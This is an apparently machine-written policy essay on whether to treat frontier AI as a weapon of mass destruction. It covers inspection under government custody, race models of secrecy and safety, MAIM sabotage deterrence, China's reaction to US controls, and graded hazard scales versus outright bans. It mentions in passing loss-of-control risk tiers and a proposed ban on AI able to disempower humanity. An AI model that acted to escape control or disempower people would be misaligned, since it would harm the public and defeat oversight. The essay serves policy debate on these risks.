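Government custody could help inspectors by giving them fewer places to visit. Officials would probably move frontier models to a few guarded sites, register the chips and record who entered. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also relies on gathering chips in declared sites, so that inspectors can confirm the chips are there and see how their owners use them. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so the task would not be unusually large.

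If data centres were classified, officials would also withhold the building permits, company documents and sales records that help outsiders find them. Employees who told a foreign inspector about a hidden cluster could go to prison. The inspectors would lack security clearances, so they could not enter a classified site unless the law made an exception.

Such exceptions are possible but take time. In 1994 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so the government could exchange some Restricted Data with other countries to help account for weapons material. American and Russian officials began negotiating an agreement to do this, but the talks broke down the following year.

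Military custody would create a further problem, because a military data centre could hold war plans, intelligence and cyber weapons next to the model that a treaty limits. In the numerical example, this is the change from 12p to 25p that made an agreement impossible. Negotiators sometimes leave such places out of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases, where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb.

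American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases for many years, so inspection is possible under military custody. But they could count warheads from the outside, while a server's exterior reveals almost nothing about the model it runs.

Secrecy would probably hinder the checking of agreements more than government custody would help it, at least at first. A classification order takes effect immediately, while the government's better records help a rival only once the government agrees to show them. Until then, the rival sees a few closed sites and has less evidence than before about whether there are others.

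The balance could shift if the government kept frontier training physically separate from military and intelligence work, as *The Manhattan Trap* recommends. In the example, this would bring the value of exposed secrets back towards 12p. The government would also have to declare its sites and chips and give foreign inspectors a legal right to enter. Inspectors would need a way to check a training run without copying the model or trusting equipment that only the host had examined. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is part of the research on this problem.

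Even then, custody would help only as long as dangerous models needed large data centres. If better methods cut that need to a few hundred chips, inspectors could account for everything at the official sites and still miss a dangerous project elsewhere. Governments that want both custody and an agreement should therefore exchange chip records before the chips are moved to classified sites and while a dangerous project is still large enough to find.

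## Secrecy and arms races

A government that hides its AI work from inspectors also hides it from rivals, who then have to guess how far it has got. Critics of WMD treatment often warn that this would start or speed up an arms race, but they tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- calling AI a weapon signals hostile intent
- secrecy makes rivals overestimate each other
- export controls push rivals to build their own technology

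Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### A race in which ignorance is safer

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

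A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given how the others behave.

For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
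|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

The zero arises because a team gains nothing by cutting safety. If a team that knows nothing cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 50.5 per cent, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But it now has a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers it by 0.005.

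This balance changes once teams know their own or each other's capabilities. With the values in the middle column, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability, so a strong team with a capability of 1.8 chooses 0.9. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The same team then chooses complete safety against a rival with 0.5, but only 0.1 against a rival with 1.7. Public knowledge is therefore dangerous whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong, while private knowledge is dangerous only when both are weak.

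In the right-hand column, where both teams are always weak, openness is safer than secrecy. A team that can see it is well ahead may choose a safety level above one third, while a team that knows only its own capability never does.

Secrecy laws cannot produce the safest condition, in which teams don't know even their own strength, because a laboratory that classifies its results still knows them. The laws can only move a race from the condition where teams know each other's strength (the bottom row of the table) to the one where each team knows only its own (the middle row). That change lowers the risk in one example and raises it in the other. Government custody might also help by merging several companies into one project. In the model, fewer teams usually mean less danger, though not always when each team knows only its own strength.

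### How luck changes the answer

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, its chance of winning is about 52 per cent if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 88 per cent if m is 20.

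They find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races with high enmity. In their main example, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when m rises above about 6. Below that, a leader with a close rival gains little by cutting corners, because luck may decide the race anyway. With public knowledge, weak states can also see how far behind they are, so they have less reason to gamble. The older model makes openness look worse because it treats m as infinite.

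Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in early research and high once developers know which steps lead to success. AI companies can now predict fairly well that more computing power will improve their models, which suggests that m is high, but a new method can still change which company is ahead.

Enmity increases the danger under all three conditions. In this model, enmity rises when states dislike each other more or when losing the race would harm them more. This gives some theoretical support to the claim about the WMD label. If the label persuaded a rival that the leader in AI would dominate everyone else, the rival would have a stronger reason to sacrifice safety.

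But neither model tests whether secrecy makes rivals overestimate each other. In both, states that cannot see a rival's capability still know the range of possibilities, so their estimates are right on average. Real governments, by contrast, can make the same mistake for years.

### Germany, Britain and the missile gap

Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that he later said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known Germany would fail. The German army had given up hope of a wartime bomb by 1942, but the Americans did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans did not even have a working reactor.

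The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, even though some worry remained that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, had raised this possibility, and calculations had shown it to be very unlikely. Secrecy thus helped cause the American overestimate, but learning the truth did not stop the project, which by then had factories, a war with Japan and a possible Soviet rival to justify it.

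Britain's exclusion from American nuclear secrets in 1946 is a better test of whether controls push other countries to build their own technology. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one off Australia in October 1952. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. The American law made an ally repeat expensive work but did not stop it from succeeding. The exclusion strengthened the case for a national bomb, but ministers also wanted the status a bomb would bring, and the government had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, before Congress passed the law.

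The missile gap shows most clearly how secrecy can lead to overestimates. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 American officials knew that the Soviet Union had about four, while the United States had 40. The boast had deceived Americans only because they could not inspect the factories, and it harmed the Soviet Union by encouraging a large American build-up. The United States still built about 1,000 intercontinental missiles after satellite photographs had exposed the mistake.

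Openness can also start a race. The Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its neighbours to do the same.

The difference is that few outsiders knew how far South Africa had got, while everyone knew the Soviet Union was building missiles. Secrecy is most likely to cause an overestimate when rivals know a programme exists but cannot tell how advanced it is. A secret American AI project would be in this position, because it would be hard to hide its data centres and the disappearance of its researchers from public life. Distrust can also outlast a programme, as it did among Soviet scientists who thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick.

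### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state would disable a rival's AI project before it produced superintelligence, rather than wait to be attacked. They present MAIM as a situation that may soon exist anyway, not as a call to attack data centres.

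| Step | What a state has to see | How secrecy interferes |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises that a rival's project threatens its survival | How close the project is to superintelligence | The rival hides test results and research methods |
| It warns the rival and threatens sabotage | Which activity crosses the line | The rival can deny the activity |
| It sabotages the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres | Where the chips and weights are, and whether the damage is lasting | The rival isolates its networks and hides spare copies |
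| Both states hold back because they expect sabotage | That the other has really held back | A halted project looks much like a hidden one |

Treating advanced AI as a WMD would weaken Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to stop theft by non-state groups while still letting rival states see progress and sabotage it. Governments cannot easily build a site that does both. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, also warn that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke rivals.

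Even without extra secrecy, states might misread each other. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress because a new algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that needed much less hardware than its American competitors. A state could miss such an advance, or take chips stockpiled for a cloud service as evidence of a secret project. Spying to monitor a rival is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods.

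Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They hope the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. Their reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an unrestrained race would be stable. But a policy of sabotage makes a false alarm more dangerous, because officials would already have the plans and the authority to act on it.

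Critics also doubt that states could agree on what would justify an attack. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as an example. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this point comes very late and that companies approach it gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. It also calls MAIM's argument circular, because the threat of attack is supposed to secure inspections, but a state would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

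Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, no rival has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring retaliation. The comparison is weak because everyone notices a blackout, while AI progress is harder to detect. Even with inside access to Anthropic, METR was left with a wide range of estimates of how fast the company's models were improving, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

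Sabotage might also merely delay a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI developers whose training is sabotaged can restart it from a saved copy. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that doing so while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Treating AI as a WMD would make that signal unreliable, because a government that moved its models to a guarded site to stop thieves would look much like one preparing to dominate its rivals.

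Some of the disagreement is about how decisive the race is. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain an overwhelming advantage when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could make a lead of months permanent. If they are right, the temptations to race and to sabotage are much stronger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make it temporary.

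Other proposals depend less on seeing what a rival is doing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI industry more resilient, so that the United States has less to fear from a rival's progress. A state that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack on uncertain evidence.

### China's response to American controls

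No government has applied the WMD label to AI, so the closest evidence of how rivals might respond comes from a different American label. In June 2026 the United States added more Chinese firms to its list of "military companies". China's commerce ministry demanded that the United States reverse the decision and threatened "resolute and forceful" countermeasures, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Rebukes US Over ‘Military’ Labeling of Its Top Firms* (2026). On 22 June China banned exports of controlled goods to 10 American entities and restricted 46 American companies' sales to its government, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026).

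A label can therefore bring retaliation, but this one also restricted business with the Pentagon, so China was responding to more than the label. China objected just as strongly to measures without a weapons label. In July, when American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, the ministry called the threats "typical acts of AI hegemony" (Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026)). In September, it defended distillation as normal practice and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

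The ministry also condemned an American order for federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures again in November over the new limits on remote access to chips. These statements are worded so similarly that they are weak evidence of how threatened Chinese leaders feel. In October the ministry still urged Washington to use the two countries' official dialogue on AI, so the controls had not ended diplomacy.

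There is better evidence that export controls encourage self-sufficiency. Fortune (2026) reports that China's drive for self-sufficiency grew after the United States restricted chip sales in 2022. An industry analyst told the magazine that the June order against Fable and Mythos was "a great move for China", which has its own chips and software. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American rules, even after the United States allowed its sale again. That September, DeepSeek released a model that could run on Huawei's chips at launch.

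But China had wanted its own technology long before the controls. It announced its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015 and a national AI plan in 2017. The controls also did damage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was not money but the ban on advanced chips. As in Britain after 1946, exclusion strengthened an existing plan and made it more expensive.

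A larger US lead would not necessarily make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, examines when a state that is behind will use a technology before making it safe. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap lowers the risk between mildly hostile states but raises it between very hostile ones. A state that fears defeat and cannot catch up safely may decide to use the technology while it is still unsafe.

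### Whether secrecy would slow Chinese laboratories

American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an estimate Finke uses. American secrecy could increase this lead by stopping Chinese companies from reading American research, querying American models or stealing their weights.

Classifying papers would probably gain the least, because leading American companies already keep most of their best training methods secret. Closing the models to the public would do more, since nobody can distil a model without access to its answers. But it would also cut off paying customers, and it would not affect Chinese companies' own research. Protecting weights better would stop the most valuable kind of theft, and companies can do much of this without making their research secret.

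Secrecy increases the American lead only if it slows China more than it slows the United States. If both countries now advance at the same pace and secrecy slowed only Chinese laboratories, by 20 per cent, the lead would grow from 7 months to 9.4 after a year, measured in progress at today's pace. If it also slowed American laboratories by 15 per cent, the lead would be only 7.6 months. These percentages are invented, but secrecy would probably slow American laboratories to some extent, because clearance rules would exclude many of the foreign researchers they depend on.

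Chinese laboratories could also respond by publishing less. American developers would lose free access to Chinese methods and models, and American officials would lose a good source of information about China's progress. Outsiders can estimate the seven-month gap largely because both countries release models that anyone can test. If both stopped, each government would have to rely on spies and on satellite pictures of data centres, which cannot show how capable a model is.

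## Controls graded by hazard instead of a single category

Much of the damage from secrecy and government custody would fall on models and research that pose little danger. The main alternative to a single WMD category is to set each model's controls by how dangerous it proves in tests. A model that barely helps an attacker would face few rules, while one that could break into a power grid would need strong protection against theft and close supervision of its users.

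Governments already grade other hazards this way. The CDC's four biosafety levels run from harmless bacteria on an open bench to Ebola in a sealed laboratory. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, according to whether an accident could seriously harm people off the site, elsewhere on the site or only close by. The category depends largely on how much radioactive material a building holds.

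AI companies have their own graded controls. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their common elements include thresholds at which an ability would pose severe risk, protection for model weights and limits on deployment. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have reached them.

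### Designing a scale

A single score would hide too much, because a model can be good at hacking and poor at biology. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Testers also have to decide whether to measure a model with or without its safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its levels by what a model could do without additional safeguards. This is the right measure for deciding how well to guard the weights, since a thief could remove the safeguards. The decision whether to let the public use the model through a company's servers is better based on what users can get it to do with the safeguards on.

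Some lawmakers would base controls on size instead of hazard. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with a company's revenue and AI spending. The top tier starts at 5 billion dollars of revenue and 10 billion of spending over three years, which covers about five companies, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Size is easy to check and indicates who can afford to comply. But a small company could cheaply train a narrow model on pathogen data and have no duties under the bill.

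Nobody is an ideal judge of a model's hazard level. The developer knows the model best but wants to sell it, private auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit, and government testers answer to politicians. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would start with government examiners and add accredited private ones only when the market for private examiners could resist capture by the industry. Government examiners need protection from pressure too. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

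The table gives an invented scale to show what the levels might require.

| Level | What tests show | Protection of weights | Who may use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little more help than a search engine gives | Ordinary company security | Anyone, including as open weights |
| 2 | Useful help for a skilled attacker | Few staff with access, and a record of each use | The public, through monitored servers |
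| 3 | Serious attacks with little human skill | Defences against foreign intelligence services | The public with strict safeguards, and vetted users with fewer |
| 4 | Decisive help in killing thousands of people | Isolated computers under government guard | Only people the government approves |

A scale also needs a way to move models to a lower level, or the highest levels will fill up with old models as AI improves. A nuclear facility can lower its category by removing plutonium, and the select agent rules exempt a weakened vaccine strain of anthrax. A developer could similarly lower a model's level by retraining it on data without dangerous material, but testers would have to check that a little further training did not restore the dangerous ability.

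A model can also become less dangerous because the world around it changes. If software makers fix the flaws it can find, its hacking skills become less useful to an attacker. Executive Order 14409 may help, since it directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. If someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, the danger remains, but strict controls on the older model do little to reduce it. Officials could then relax those controls, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done, but they should record the reason so that nobody mistakes the change for a finding of safety.

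### The November 2026 framework

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper that circulated in November 2026, proposes such a scale for the United States. It says the country should treat AI the way it treats "nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens, and weapons systems", and it borrows from those fields the practice of matching safeguards to danger. It does not call for secrecy or government ownership.

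The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define the hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover WMD, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, with an implementation plan. The paper does not specify how many levels there would be or how a model could move to a lower one.

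Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as government inspectors do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while a model was in development. Their work would cover only national security, so they could not interfere with the political content of a chatbot's answers or a company's prices. The paper does not specify whether they could block a release. If they could, the scheme would have to respect constitutional limits on licensing speech.

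The penalties are less complete. A company that knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented its systems could face civil liability and penalties for the resulting harm. But the paper gives no amounts, and it puts these penalties in its section on military and intelligence AI, so it is unclear whether they would apply to a company that sold only to civilians. The FRONTIER Act specifies fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. One violation that lasted a year could cost a company with 5 billion dollars in revenue about 7 per cent of that revenue.

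The six-month deadline looks optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned that the severe-risk tests and outside audits in another proposed framework relied on methods that did not yet exist and would take years to develop. Agencies could probably publish usable cyber levels first, because testers can check automatically whether an attack worked. Levels for loss of control would take longer, since researchers still disagree about what to measure.

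Congress has bills with similar features. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act is closest to the November framework, because it would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet official safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. It and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations for testing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

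### The June order and what followed

Executive Order 14409 sets a single threshold, based on cyber ability, and requires no safeguards for models that meet it. Its text in the Federal Register gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test and design a voluntary process. A developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will receive the model before the public does.

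A White House official said agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and were discussing next steps with the industry, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *AI models are escaping their cages*. The framework was not public. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the White House had shared broad details with a handful of companies, and that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked it to release the rest. Some developers also wanted clearer rules. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* called for a "consistent and repeatable approach" to testing and warned that an undefined federal process would not provide one.

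The administration has since put more of its public effort into the separate accord it signed with six companies in September. On 3 December, its AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Each company is to hire an outside safety auditor by 31 December, with deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Companies must also form internal monitoring teams by the end of the year, but face no penalty for missing that deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

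According to Brundage (2026), outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims. Outside auditors could improve this situation, but each company will choose its own auditor, and no public standard defines what the auditor must find. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues instead that vetting should be compulsory, since the United States already regulates other products before they reach the public.

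### Bans by trait and published export rules

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would prohibit some systems whatever safeguards they had. Under the summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy AI that has either of two traits:

- it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so
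- it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that this regulator would be a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

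The first trait measures breadth, which is a poor guide to danger. A narrow model that could design pathogens but do little else would not be covered, while a harmless office assistant might be banned for matching people at enough tasks. The ban's reach also depends heavily on whether models are compared with an average adult or an expert, because frontier models already outperform most people at many kinds of mental work. The second trait is closer to what the sponsors fear, but a test for it would be hard to design and dangerous to run. One advantage of a ban over a scale is that companies could not negotiate their way to a lower level. A ban makes most sense for systems that no known safeguard could control.

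The published export threshold that Mayer Brown suggested would be much narrower. The Commerce Department could, for example, require a licence before a company gives foreigners a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in up-to-date operating systems without human help. The government's cyber test is classified, so Commerce would need either a public test, which companies could train their models to fail, or an official decision on each model. The rule would also do nothing about attackers inside the United States.

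### One model under three systems

Suppose a company has trained a model that reaches level 3 for cyberattacks but only level 1 for biology on the invented scale. It shows no sign of evading human control. Millions of people would use it for programming, translation and office work.

| | Full WMD treatment | Hazard scale | June process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | None to the public | Public release with cyber safeguards, and fuller access for vetted defenders | The company decides, after up to 30 days of government access if it takes part |
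| Foreign users | Excluded, apart from allies with a special agreement | Same safeguards as for Americans | No limit in the order, though Commerce could still send a letter |
| Outside testers | Clearance needed, and review before publication | Federal examiners get full access, while others still need the company's permission | Company's permission needed, and the government's score stays secret |

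Treating this model fully as a WMD would protect best against misuse, but almost all the people shut out would be harmless. A translator, for instance, would lose access to the model because of one of its abilities that they never use.

Under the hazard scale, the company could offer a public version that refuses dangerous cyber requests and give security firms a version with fewer restrictions, much as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. The company would not need strict biology filters, which sometimes block legitimate medical questions. But a thief who copies the weights gets every ability at once, so the weights would need protection that matches the model's highest hazard level.

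The November framework does not mention nationality, so foreign users would be treated like Americans only if the agencies wrote the safeguards that way. The agencies would have good reason to do so, because the June export order ended when Anthropic improved its safeguards for everyone, and a company can monitor requests more reliably than it can check users' nationality.

The June process would burden the company least. If it cooperated, officials could warn it about dangerous abilities and help choose which defenders got the model first. But if it refused, the order would let it release the model to everyone, even as open weights.

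If the model reached level 4 for biology, the hazard scale would require government guards and official approval for each user, which is close to full WMD treatment. A government can therefore keep the strictest controls available without applying them to every frontier model. The June process would not detect the biological danger, because it tests only cyber ability.

### Where a hazard scale could fail

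Tests can miss a model's abilities. If a model fails a hacking task in 100 separate attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row in about one in twenty such tests. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect about 30 successes. If testers ran 3,000 attempts and all of them failed, the highest plausible success rate would fall to about 0.1 per cent. But extra attempts don't help if the attacker knows a better way to prompt the model than the testers do.

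Defenders of the scale can reply that a WMD category needs tests too, unless it covers every large model regardless of what it can do. Graded controls also make mistakes easier to correct. Resident examiners can keep testing after release, and the rules could place a model one level higher when its results are close to a threshold. Moving a server-access model up a level requires a new safeguard or a restriction on users rather than a criminal case. The scale would still fail if a disaster were the first sign of an ability that testing had missed, which is a good reason to be especially cautious about biology.

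Levels also invite lobbying, because a small change in a threshold could be worth billions of dollars to a company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had stalled, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Even the voluntary order of June 2026 met resistance. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), President Trump rejected a draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the two as nearly identical.

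Resident examiners can come under the same influence. In 2009 a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its staff too deferential to the banks they supervised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this risk by moving its resident inspectors to another plant after about seven years. AI examiners would probably need shorter postings and a ban on joining the companies they had inspected, because those companies could offer them several times a government salary.

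A single category would not remove the incentive to lobby, because companies would fight even harder over a rule that could close their business than over one that required a filter. Published levels at least let outsiders see when officials weaken them, whereas nobody outside the government can tell whether the classified threshold has moved. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups asked for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits, and for states to keep the right to set stricter rules. If states kept that right, a company that had persuaded officials to weaken the federal levels would still have to comply with California's rules.

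The hardest problem is that nobody can impose a higher level's controls on weights that people have already downloaded. A developer might release a model at level 1, and a user might discover a year later that further training takes it to level 3. The best response is to set a stricter standard for releases that cannot be reversed. Before a company published any weights, testers would remove the safeguards, train the model further on dangerous material and grade the result. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Senate bill that would apply part of this idea by requiring Energy Department testing before deployment and counting an open-source release as deployment.

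Such a rule would sometimes keep a useful model private because of what a skilled user might do to it. Like an export licence, it would not bind developers in other countries. An attacker could still run a level 3 model that a Chinese company had published, whether American models were under this rule or full WMD treatment.
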